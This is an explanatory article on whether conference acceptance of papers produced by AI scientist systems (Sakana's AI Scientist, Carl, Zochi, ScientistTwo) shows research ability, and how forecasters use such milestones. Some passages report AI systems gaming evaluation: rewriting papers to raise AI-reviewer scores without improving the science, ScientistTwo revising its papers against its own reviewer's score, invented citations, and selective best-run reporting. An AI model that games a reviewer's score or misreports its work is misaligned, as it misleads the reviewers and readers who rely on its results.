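# Peer-review acceptance as a capability milestone for AI scientist systems

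## What does it mean for an AI system's paper to be accepted?

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that carries a research project from an idea through experiments to a written paper, with little or no human work. Since 2025, the developers of such systems have submitted some of these papers to scientific conferences. When reviewers approved one, the developers offered it as evidence that AI can do research. Forecasters now also write questions about AI progress that resolve on acceptance, meaning a venue's decision, based on peer reviews, to include a submitted paper. How strong acceptance is as evidence depends on how the systems make papers and how conferences choose among them.

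### From idea to manuscript

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built The AI Scientist, one of the best-known systems, with university researchers in Britain and Canada. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe four phases of work. They limited the work to machine learning because experiments in that field typically run entirely on a computer.

A user first names a subfield, and a language model builds up an archive of research ideas, each with a title, an argument for why the question is interesting and a plan of experiments. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards any idea that is too similar to published work.

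The system then runs experiments. The first version needed a human-written starting program for each topic, but Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed that need in the second. The newer version writes its own code, runs it and branches out from the result, so the experiments form a tree. If a script crashes, or if a second model that inspects images finds problems with the charts, the system marks that branch as buggy and may try to repair it. The system first builds a working prototype, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and finally runs ablations, which change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising branch and the search continues from there, so the system has abandoned much of what it ran by the time it starts writing the paper.

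To write the paper, the system fills in a blank conference template using its notes and plots, and searches the literature again for work to cite. The whole process usually takes between several hours and a little over 15 hours.

The last kind of review is self-review, in which an automated reviewer, a language-model system, reads a paper and returns scores and an accept or reject recommendation. Lu and colleagues' reviewer follows the reviewing guidelines of a leading conference. It produces five separate reviews, and a model acting as the committee member in charge merges them into one decision. By the developers' own measurements, it matches real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers match each other. They used its scores to compare versions of The AI Scientist running on different language models and with different amounts of computing power, so the project was using automated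 review well before any human reviewer saw a paper.

### How a conference decides

Computer scientists publish mainly at large annual conferences, whereas researchers in most other sciences publish mainly in journals. The main machine learning conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their review procedures differ in detail but share a basic structure.

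Reviewing is double-blind. Authors remove their names from the paper and any attached code, and they never learn who reviewed them. The blinding is imperfect because authors may post a copy with their names on it online, though NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to search for it. Each paper goes to several reviewers, usually at least three. ICLR asks them to answer four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is.

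Reviewers also score the paper. At NeurIPS they rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and the whole paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), where 3 is "borderline reject" and 4 is "borderline accept". Authors reply to the reviews, the reviewers discuss, and some change their minds. At ICLR in 2025, the average score rose from 4.78 to 5.14 over the discussion period.

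An area chair then writes a meta-review, which sums up the reviews and discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. Area chairs are researchers who each handle a batch of papers (about 14 on average at ICLR that year). A senior area chair checks that they apply similar standards.

Neither ICLR nor NeurIPS sets a pass mark for papers. In the 2025 *Area Chair Guidelines*, ICLR's organisers declined to share the distribution of scores and told area chairs to go by the reviews and the quality of the paper. NeurIPS tells its area chairs not to focus too much on the scores. The "acceptance threshold" that people often mention is better understood as the average score above which, in hindsight, most papers were accepted. Close to that level, the outcome depends on judgement, and reviewers disagree about the same paper more than outsiders often expect. ICLR required the area chair and reviewers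 to meet about every borderline case.

All of this describes the main track, the selective central programme of a conference. Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings, usually on a single theme, that tend to accept a larger share of submissions. ICLR (2025) received 11,603 main-track submissions and accepted 3,704, or 32%. Sakana AI submitted to one of the conference's 40 workshops, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which accepted 70% of submissions.

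The two venues also have different standards. In its guidelines for main-track reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says it expects strong support for a paper's ideas, whereas the ideas in workshop papers "may be only partially supported or in progress". ICBINB exists to collect deep learning ideas that did not work out, but a negative result in the NeurIPS main track has to contradict something researchers widely believe and needs deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment failed.

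Acceptance rates depend on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) reported a rate of 27.4% for the following year, or 5,355 acceptances out of 19,525 submissions. But authors withdrew about 5,000 of those papers, and the organisers removed several hundred more for breaking rules. Among the 13,763 papers that stayed in until a decision, the rate was 39%. Both figures are correct, but a comparison between venues (or between AI and human submissions) can be misleading if it mixes them.

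An AI system cannot formally have a paper accepted at NeurIPS, because the conference bars language models and AI agents from authorship on the grounds that an author must take responsibility for the content. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* takes a similar view of responsibility. It requires authors to disclose in the paper any use of AI to propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods or interpret results, which is nearly everything an AI scientist system does. So "an AI system's paper" reaches reviewers either under the names of people who take responsibility for it or, as in Sakana AI's case, by special arrangement with the organisers.

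### What reviewers see and what they seldom check

Reviewers judge a manuscript, which at NeurIPS has at most nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices. The paper's numbers come from its artifacts (code, data, logs and intermediate results). NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code but does not require it, and both NeurIPS and ICLR tell reviewers that they need not read supplementary material.

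Reviewers often have no code to examine. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 40% of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2019 came with code at submission, compared with 74.4% of accepted papers when the final versions were due. For many papers, then, code arrived after the decision or not at all. More recently, *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at each of the five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences it examined.

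The review forms allow reviewers to check a paper lightly. ICML asks reviewers whether they checked any proofs or experimental designs and, if so, which ones, a question that would be of little use if every reviewer checked everything. NeurIPS reviewers rate their confidence on a five-point scale, and the form defines the middle rating, "fairly confident", to include reviewers who may not have carefully checked the mathematics and other details.

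Reviewers can therefore miss many problems. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) lists failed runs, the choice of random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers that make one run differ from the next) and the tuning of baselines (the rival methods that a new method has to beat). An author who tunes the new method for a week and the baseline for an hour can report an honest-looking improvement. Hicsonmez and colleagues add cases where the code trains a model on its test data, or where authors report the best of several training attempts without disclosing the others.

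Human authors do all of this too, but the worry is greater for AI scientist systems because a system like The AI Scientist normally runs many variants and carries forward the best. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of hidden flaws in the output of such systems, had a language-model auditor look for four kinds of methodological flaw. The auditor performed close to chance when given only the paper, and significantly better on all four when also given the logs and code. A human expert might pick up more from the text, but expertise is of limited help if the manuscript omits the relevant information. When a paper has human authors, a reviewer can at least assume that somebody with a reputation to lose has looked at the code. For a fully automated paper, that assumption holds only if the developers looked at it themselves, as Sakana AI's team did.

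### Three claims on one acceptance

A capability milestone is an event that people take as a sign that AI systems have gained a particular ability. Yamada and colleagues called their workshop result a "critical milestone for AI science", and Lu and colleagues used the word "milestone" again in *Nature* a year later. Announcements of this kind tend to conflate three claims: that the paper is sound, that the system can do research, and that the automation of research is under way.

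Peer review most directly assesses whether a paper is sound. Reviewers have to say whether the evidence supports the claims, and an acceptance means that a few competent people found no fatal problem in what they read. Acceptance to a main track also suggests that they found the paper reasonably interesting and original, since main-track reviewers reject many correct papers for being dull or derivative. As already described, reviewers who see only the manuscript cannot vouch for anything beyond it.

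Whether an AI system can do research depends on everything it produces. One accepted paper is much stronger evidence of that ability if it was one of three attempts than if it was one of three thousand. Readers therefore need to know how many papers the system generated and its developers submitted, including those that failed or went unreported. They also need to know how much a human did in choosing which ideas and drafts to keep, because picking promising projects is a good part of a researcher's skill. Conference reviewers have no reason to ask about either, since their job is to select papers and an author's other efforts are irrelevant to that.

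Automated research means research in which AI systems do the work that human researchers did, at comparable quality and without their direction. Whether science is done this way depends on costs, on the range of fields and problems the systems can handle, and on whether other researchers rely on the results. Acceptance is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A laboratory could hand most of its experiments to AI agents and never submit a paper about them, and a system could have workshop papers accepted for years while working researchers ignored everything it wrote.

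People use acceptance as a proxy for scientific worth mainly because nobody can measure that worth directly, at least not in the year a paper appears. One advantage is that the developer neither sets the criteria nor judges the paper. Reviewers also apply the same form to human work, usually without knowing who or what wrote the paper, and human researchers' careers depend on the result. Lu and colleagues call submission to blind review "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of their system. That is too strong, given how much the reviewers cannot see, but blind review is a better test than a benchmark that the developers picked and scored themselves.

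The standing objection to any proxy is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people or systems aim at it. Human researchers have aimed at acceptance for decades, and it has kept most of its value. AI scientist systems can aim at it with far less effort, and with an automated reviewer they can practise as often as they like. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) showed how easily scores can be raised. They had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers gave the rewritten papers higher scores. The finding applies directly to the self-review step but only by analogy to a human committee, because the reviewers were AI systems.

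## What have developers claimed on the strength of accepted papers?

In 2025, three companies announced that human reviewers had approved papers by their AI scientist systems. Each company called its result a first of some kind. The claims were mostly accurate if read with their caveats, which are important.

### Sakana AI's three papers

The best-known announcement is Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). The company wrote that, to its knowledge, its system had produced the "first fully AI-generated paper" to pass the same peer review that human scientists go through. The workshop that reviewed the paper never published it, despite the announcement's title, and strictly speaking never accepted it.

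The company had agreed with the organisers of the ICBINB workshop at ICLR 2025 to limit its submissions to three papers, so as not to overburden the reviewers. ICLR's leadership consented, as did an ethics board at the University of British Columbia (UBC), where some of the researchers worked. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in all, and its reviewers knew that some were AI-generated, but not which.

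One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. It reported a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining familiar elements in new ways. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three after review, so the organisers never wrote a meta-review and could in theory still have rejected the paper. Sakana AI was open about this, and a footnote defined "passing" as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. Lu and colleagues later reported that the organisers would very likely have accepted the paper, so the missing decision matters little. The paper's rank is more informative. It ranked in the top 45% of submissions at a workshop that accepted 70%, so if decisions followed scores, it would have been somewhat below the middle of the accepted group.

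Sakana AI has described the human role in two different ways. In 2025 the company wrote that people "merely" gave the system a broad topic and picked three papers to submit. In *Nature* a year later, Lu and colleagues wrote that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". They selected for ideas that suited the workshop, code that implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, and correct formatting. Nobody edited the text or the experiments.

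Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with others. The system would have produced them, but the workshop had agreed to review only three papers, so somebody would still have had to pick out the three good ones from a larger set to submit. The check on the code also matters, because reviewers seldom check code themselves.

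The team then reviewed its own three papers as if for the ICLR main track, released the reviews, and concluded that none met that bar. In 2025 it thought all three might qualify for a workshop, but in *Nature* it judged that only one did. The mistakes it found included a citation that credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network from 1997, to a 2016 work by a different author.

In the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues called the experiment a version of an "AI scientist Turing test". The comparison is loose. In the test Alan Turing proposed, a questioner tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's, whereas the workshop's reviewers had to decide whether a paper was good enough to accept. A reviewer could have been certain that a machine wrote the paper and still have given it a 7. In a post about the *Nature* paper, Sakana AI changed the phrase to the "Turing Test" of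 science and added that the machine-written paper had outscored 55% of human-authored ones, which restates the ranking given earlier.

The abstract in *Nature* is more careful. It refers to "the first round of peer review" for a workshop and gives the workshop's acceptance rate in the next sentence. Some retellings were less careful. UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), a university news item, describes the submission of a single paper, although three were submitted and only one succeeded. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) mentions the workshop but calls the result the first case of a fully AI-authored paper "clearing formal academic scrutiny". The organisers of a NeurIPS (2026) workshop with a track for AI-authored papers listed the result first among their reasons for holding it.

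### Carl and Zochi

The start-up Autoscience had made its claim earlier. AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer-reviewed papers* (2025), dated 3 March, presented the company's system, Carl, as the first to write papers that passed double-blind review. ICLR workshops had accepted three of Carl's four submissions in the Tiny Papers track. According to ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025*, the conference had created that track for newcomers and researchers without the resources for a full paper. Sakana AI criticised an unnamed group whose description fits Autoscience, saying that people had written the related-work section and polished the language, and that reviewers had on average recommended rejection. In *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, Buntz (2025) reported Autoscience's claims that Carl had a better success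 rate than Sakana's system and, unlike it, had gone through meta-review and had not relied on a workshop for negative results. By then another ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by Carl.

In 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi to its main conference. The conference was selective, with 1,700 main-conference acceptances from more than 8,300 submissions (ACL, 2025). In a statement reposted as *Zochi publishes a paper*, Intology called Zochi "the first PhD-level agent" and wrote that it had passed peer review "independently". Intology submitted only this paper, and its meta-review score of 4 put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. But an earlier version had already been through an ICLR workshop, and people checked all the results and code before submission and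 wrote the rebuttal to the reviewers. This makes "independently" hard to defend, and a PhD usually requires more than one good paper.

| System | Venue and track | Submitted | Accepted | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (Sakana AI) | ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results | 3 | 1 scored above the threshold; withdrawn before a decision | Named the topic, filtered outputs at each stage, chose the three papers |
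| Carl (Autoscience), first papers | ICLR 2025 workshops, Tiny Papers track | 4 | 3 | "Minimal" involvement, by the launch account; more, if Sakana AI's criticism refers to Carl |
| Carl, later paper | ICLR 2025 workshop, full-length paper | Not stated | 1 | Edited citations and formatting |
| Zochi (Intology) | ACL 2025, main track | 1 | 1 | Named the research area, made figures, fixed minor errors, checked results and code, wrote the rebuttal |

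### The case for peer review as a test

Developers had good reasons to choose peer review as a test. Outsiders decide whether to accept a paper, so a developer can fail in public, as Sakana AI did with two of its three papers.

Blinding makes the decision fairer. The ICBINB reviewers could not favour a paper as a technical feat, or mark it down because a machine had written it, unless they correctly guessed its origin. Sakana AI raised the possibility of bias against AI-generated science when it asked whether reviewers should judge such work on its merits before learning where it came from.

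Peer review also covers the whole research process, whereas most benchmarks test one part of it, such as writing code that passes a set of checks. Reviewers can reject a paper because the question is dull, the experiment does not answer it or the text makes no sense, so a system that is excellent at one stage and very bad at another will usually fail. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's chief executive, told Buntz that Carl had to deliver "legitimate, end-to-end" research, from the hypothesis to the manuscript. Reviewers also want something new, so a system cannot pass just by recalling an answer from its training data, which is a constant worry with benchmarks.

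Finally, human researchers face the same test, so people in the field have a sense of what passing it means. Cowan argued that peer review builds credibility for automated researchers as it does for human ones. Intology pointed out that most PhD students in computer science work for several years before they publish at a venue like ACL. The comparison is less impressive for workshop papers, but the difference in speed is still large. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, estimated that a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. The AI Scientist took less than a day, and its co-developer Jeff Clune estimated the cost at about $140.

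These arguments best support a modest claim like Cowan's, that Carl's first papers were "a demonstration that this kind of automated research is possible". One success is enough to support that claim, however many drafts the developers discarded. Human selection does not undermine it either, provided that people did not do the research themselves. Before 2025, it was reasonable to doubt that any system could get from a broad topic to a paper that independent reviewers approved of. Sakana AI's experiment largely settled that doubt, at least for workshops.

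Lu and colleagues also argue that a weak first success deserves more attention than its quality alone would justify, because machine learning methods that barely work often become very good within a few years. Their own automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer models, which fits the argument but is not independent evidence.

### Objections and the developers' own caveats

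Researchers outside the project were less impressed. Schneider told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could surely get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of them. This is a serious objection to any claim that The AI Scientist matches good human researchers, since one in three is well below the workshop's 70%, though three papers are too few to measure a rate. It is a weaker objection to the claim that automated research is possible, because a mediocre graduate student can do research.

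Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, said the approach was "without any real novelty". Her criticism concerns the system's design and has little bearing on the value of the acceptance. If an unoriginal arrangement of existing models can produce a passable paper, most of the ability lies in the models, and other teams should be able to do the same.

Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expected AI-written papers to make things "much worse" for reviewers and said that the main conference's rules do not allow purely AI-written submissions. But conferences usually cannot detect such papers reliably. Announced acceptances are therefore a poor count of how often AI-written papers get through, because developers who follow the rules cannot openly repeat Sakana AI's experiment in ICLR's main track and authors who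 break them have no reason to announce their acceptances. Zochi's paper was the only main-track acceptance in *Scientific American*'s account of the field, and people had done part of the work on it.

The developers conceded much of this. Clune called the papers "okay but not great" and said that their parts did not fit together well. Lu and colleagues wrote that their system cannot yet meet the standards of top venues, "nor even do so consistently for workshops". They said its common failures include underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations, weak methods, duplicated figures and invented or inaccurate citations. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the abstract the developers prepared for the workshop, adds that checking the system's output takes a lot of time, which the $140 estimate may well leave out. Sakana AI warned against a future in which the sole purpose of such systems is to pass peer review.

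Developers had little to gain from admitting these faults, so the admissions are easy to believe. But at the end of the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues write that their success "signals the dawn of a new era" in which discovery is no longer only a human pursuit. One workshop paper is not enough evidence for that claim, which depends almost entirely on the expectation that systems will keep improving.

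### From acceptance to predicted acceptance

When Autoscience raised $14 million in March 2026, it still used Carl's papers as a credential, but R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* also reported a silver medal and introduced a newer agent, Mira. In its press release, Autoscience promised a virtual laboratory that can "invent, validate, and deploy" specialised machine learning models. This changes what counts as success, because customers can test a model themselves instead of relying on a reviewer.

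*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), from Google, describes a system that starts from a paper already accepted at a leading conference, looks for its limitations and tries to beat its results. The researchers still frame their claims in terms of acceptance, but they don't rely on conference reviewers to judge the system's work. The system succeeded on 86 of the 107 papers it was given. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, because a few large gains raised the average.

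Once the system has a draft, an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises it. Other agents run extra experiments to answer the criticism and revise the paper, and the cycle repeats until the score reaches 8 out of 10 or the budget runs out. Nam and colleagues then scored both the finished papers and the original human papers with ScholarPeer and with a second automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the system had not used during development.

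| Source of the problems | ScholarPeer: human papers | ScholarPeer: ScientistTwo | Stanford reviewer: human papers | Stanford reviewer: ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, accepted papers | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted papers | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026, spotlight papers | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

On this basis, Nam and colleagues report that ScientistTwo's papers surpass the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. They write of one paper, whose reviewers were the two language-model systems, that "evaluated under the ICLR peer-review procedures, this AI-authored paper is accepted".

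The Stanford scores deserve more weight, because ScientistTwo had revised its papers to get better reviews from ScholarPeer. On the Stanford scores, its papers lead the human ones by 0.1 points for NeurIPS and by 0.2 for ICLR, a comparison of only five human papers with four by the system. Its papers score below the ICML spotlights, a smaller group that the conference singled out from its accepted papers, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system has not reached that level. The system's averages leave out the 21 problems on which it failed, while the human averages include the papers it failed to beat.

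In a test on the ICML problems, a first round of simulated review raised the share of papers that the Stanford reviewer would accept from 49.0% to 73.5%. A second round lowered that share slightly, to 69.4%, although the share that ScholarPeer would accept rose from 79.6% to 93.9%. The first round therefore probably improved the papers in ways that a different reviewer could detect, but there is no sign that the second did.

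ScientistTwo's task was also narrower than The AI Scientist's. Each problem came from a paper that human reviewers had already found worthwhile, so the system did not have to find a good question. It also cost much more, at about $3,800 per paper, and each paper took two to three days.

Two other parts of the evaluation go beyond normal conference review. Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of the papers with accepted human work and rated them equal overall. Google's researchers also ran an integrity audit that Meng and Pfister (2026) had introduced two months earlier in *Science One Framework*. It checks whether rerunning the code gives the reported scores, whether the code follows the task's rules, whether the references exist, and whether the paper describes the code accurately.

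All 49 papers in the audit passed every check. Before the system had agents to correct faults, only 39 of 50 papers described their code accurately, and 19 of 1,840 references were invented. A reviewer with only the manuscript could easily miss such faults, so the audit is an advance on a score alone. But it is an internal audit, since Meng and Pfister also co-wrote the ScientistTwo paper, and none of its four checks covers whether rival methods were tuned fairly.

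The automated reviewers also disagree with the human reviewers behind the earlier announcements. Nam and colleagues ran both automated reviewers on papers that other developers had released, and neither accepted any of the three by The AI Scientist's second version or the two by Zochi. They conclude that current rival systems "cannot produce expert-level research results". The rejections of The AI Scientist's papers fit its team's own view that they were below main-track standard. Zochi's rejections are harder to explain, because ACL's reviewers had put a Zochi paper in the top tenth of submissions. If that paper is one of the two, either ACL's reviewers or the automated ones were badly wrong about it.

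Even the same automated reviewer can give very different acceptance rates. *FARS* (2026), a report on another automated research system, applied the Stanford reviewer to papers by seven systems and set the acceptance threshold at a score of 6. Only 1.8% of FARS's papers reached it, and none from the other systems did. Three months later, Nam and colleagues reported a 72.1% acceptance rate for ScientistTwo. Its papers scored higher, but the threshold was also lower. The reviewer accepted 76.3% of the human-written NeurIPS papers in their study, which would be arithmetically impossible with a threshold of 6 because those papers averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

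## How do forecasters use acceptance as a milestone?

Forecasters need outcomes that people can check independently and agree on. An automated reviewer's verdict is a poor choice because whoever runs the reviewer also sets the threshold. A conference's list of accepted papers is public and outside the developers' control, so several forecasting questions about AI depend on publication. These questions differ widely in what would count as a "yes", and some have little to do with research ability.

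### Questions about the author list

Metaculus, a website that pools probability estimates from its users, has a question titled *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published*, which covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and has a deadline at the end of 2027. The question belongs to a series about AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI agents start to automate AI research in 2027. In 2025 the pooled estimate was 80%, from 95 forecasters, according to a listing beside an older Metaculus question by Tamay (2019). By June 2026 it had fallen to 63%, from 118 forecasters.

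The estimate fell over that period even though AI scientist systems improved. The simplest explanation is that little time was left and no such paper had appeared. The question's wording is also a problem, and this is easiest to see in a related question with a one-sentence rule.

Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025) was a real-money market on the same three conferences. It would resolve Yes if one of them published a paper before 2026, not counting preprints, that "lists an AI as an author". The market resolved No after $30,382 of trading.

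Under this rule, the answer depends on who is listed as an author, regardless of who did the research. If an AI system conceives, runs and writes up a whole project but its developers submit the paper under their own names, the answer is still No. The answer is Yes even when people do all the work and list a chatbot as an author as a joke, provided the conference lets the name stand.

Conferences have reasons not to accept papers with AI authors. NeurIPS bars AI agents from authorship. ICLR's policy on language models doesn't explicitly ban them as authors, but it treats a substantial falsehood introduced by a model as an ethics violation by the paper's authors, which makes little sense if the author is the model. ICML's rules create a practical obstacle, since every author must have an account on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions.

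A Yes therefore depends mostly on whether the organisers of one conference decide to allow an AI author. They could accept a weak system as an author or refuse an excellent one. Kalshi barred the conferences' employees from trading, which was sensible because the conferences' rules could settle the outcome.

It would have been a mistake to read Kalshi's No result as evidence that AI systems could not yet write acceptable papers. Zochi's paper was accepted to ACL's main conference in 2025, but ACL was not one of the market's three venues. NeurIPS (2025) welcomed the use of any suitable tool in preparing papers, so authors could rely heavily on AI there without affecting the market.

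### Questions about who wrote the paper

Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* concerns "AI-written" papers in the top 50 scientific journals in the Scimago rankings, whether or not an AI is listed as an author. This criterion is closer to what people want to know than an author list is, but it is harder to check, because only the authors know for certain how they produced the text. "Written" is also ambiguous, because a language model can write up research that people did.

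The same site has a question on the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* has the same weakness as the conference questions because it also depends on a name. Forecasters' median dates for both journal questions have changed a lot. The middle column comes from an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022).

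| Event | Median in January 2025 | Median in August 2025 | Median in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written paper in a top-50 journal | June 2029 | September 2028 | November 2027 |
| Computer program listed as an author in the *Annals of Mathematics* | May 2030 | November 2029 | December 2028 |

For the top-50 question, the expected wait fell from nearly four and a half years to less than a year and a half. This probably reflects growing respect for the systems, but it is weak evidence because only 23 people had forecast on the question in June 2026, and their combined forecast put a quarter of the probability after May 2030.

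### Bets on research itself

Forecasters can use a journal's standard as a milestone even if nobody submits a paper to the journal. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) describes a bet between Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt. Other people can trade on the outcome at Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, the best AI models can produce number theory papers as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025. The models must work without detailed mathematical guidance, and the computing must cost at most $100,000 per paper. Litt decides whether they have succeeded.

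Litt and Besiroglu's bet closes several loopholes that the author-list questions leave open. The AI has to do novel research on its own, not just produce a paper that passes for research. It also has to be able to do this repeatedly, which guards against counting one lucky success selected from many failures. The budget is Litt's rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper. Litt called the bet a proxy for whether the best models have an "absolute advantage over top mathematicians in doing math research", a far stronger claim than that a model once got a paper through peer review.

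Traders put the chance of success at 63% in April 2026. Metaculus happened to give the same figure for an AI-authored conference paper, which requires a change of policy rather than sustained research at the top of a field. The April price is now out of date, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI came in November 2026. Litt had said that the market should resolve Yes if an AI autonomously proved something like that hypothesis, so whether the proof settles the bet depends on how much of the work the AI did alone.

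That uncertainty is the main weakness of a question about autonomy. One trader was wary of betting against the AI because a company could claim success while hiding a lot of human guidance. Another cited Zochi's acceptance at ACL as proof that AI could "autonomously do (simple) AI research". That trader used an acceptance as evidence for something much harder, and "autonomously" overstates what happened because Zochi had a lot of help from people.

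Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* describes a $1,000 bet in which three judges will assess how the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026 were made. A paper counts as autonomous if an AI agent received one high-level goal and then did everything from the literature review to the write-up, while people only approved, rejected or lightly redirected the work. The judges test this by asking whether the human contribution would fit into fewer than ten short instructions. The answer is Yes if at least 10 of the 20 papers qualify.

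The bet measures AI's share of the papers that the field already values, which is close to the definition of automated research. A large advantage is that it doesn't matter how many bad papers AI systems produced or how many their developers threw away. The bar is very high, though, because a paper fails if a researcher made real scientific decisions along the way, even if the agent did 80% of the typing. Traders gave Yes an 11% chance in March 2026, but the answer could be No even if AI did most of the labour in the field.

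The bet will be hard to judge. The terms do not say how to choose the top 20 papers, and two of the three judges were still unnamed in March. The judges also need to know how many instructions a person gave, which no published paper has to report. ICLR's required disclosures would not be enough, because a statement that AI helped design experiments does not show who made the decisions.

### What researchers expected in 2023

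Forecasters used acceptance as a milestone before any AI scientist system had reached it. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, and received about 250 estimates per task. In one task, an AI system is given a one-sentence research question in machine learning. With no further human input, it has to run a study that helps to answer the question and write a paper good enough for one of the field's top conferences to accept.

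This wording is better than the wording of the later questions on author lists because it concerns quality and autonomy and does not require a conference to admit an AI author. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build such a system in less than a year if it chose to, so the milestone could be met without anyone submitting a paper.

The researchers gave only six tasks less than an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and the paper-writing task was one of them. Their aggregate date for it fell after 2033 but before 2047, the year by which they gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They expected AI to be able to replicate a published machine learning study somewhat sooner.

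Those estimates now look much too late. Zochi's main-track acceptance came less than two years after the survey. People contributed to the paper, so it does not strictly meet the survey's wording. But the survey question was only about what a top laboratory could build within a year, and by that standard the task was probably feasible by 2026 at the latest.

The same researchers expected full automation of the AI researcher's job to come much later than AI that can write an acceptable paper, and even later than 2047. Their answers were inconsistent, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues suspect that the way they framed the questions explains part of the gap. The exact dates therefore deserve little trust, but the people who write and review these papers evidently saw a large difference between producing one and doing the job.

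### A trend line from an automated reviewer

Lu and colleagues made a different kind of forecast in their *Nature* paper. They ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and scored the resulting papers with their automated reviewer. Newer models generally produced higher-scoring papers. In a linear fit, release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517), and the trend was very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.00001). They wrote that the trend "strongly implies" that future versions of their system will be substantially more capable.

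The direction of the inference is reasonable. Better models write better code and make fewer mistakes, which probably improves the papers at least somewhat. The plot is less useful for predicting when the system will produce papers of main-track quality. By the reviewer's scores, papers from the most recent models were only approaching the borderline for a workshop. The plot also combines two versions of The AI Scientist, so some of the rise may come from the software around the model.

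A bigger difficulty is the automated reviewer itself. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66%, which matches the agreement between human reviewers. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. A reviewer this lenient can still rank papers usefully, but its scores do not translate directly into human acceptances. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers reward rewriting that leaves the science unchanged. Newer models write better, which could explain part of the trend.

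Besides the plot, Lu and colleagues cited a finding that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. They took this as a sign that many problems with coding and debugging would soon go away, but they were less sure about invented facts and about whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. Their case for future progress therefore rests partly on a measurement unrelated to papers, and the main forecasts of automated AI research rely even more on such measurements.

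### What the main forecasts use instead

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 to find out which evidence would change forecasters' minds. The participants were eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional computing power.

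The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI systems had passed various tests. When the test was outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. This condition removed most of the disagreement between the groups, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. The sample was tiny, so this pattern is more interesting than the exact medians.

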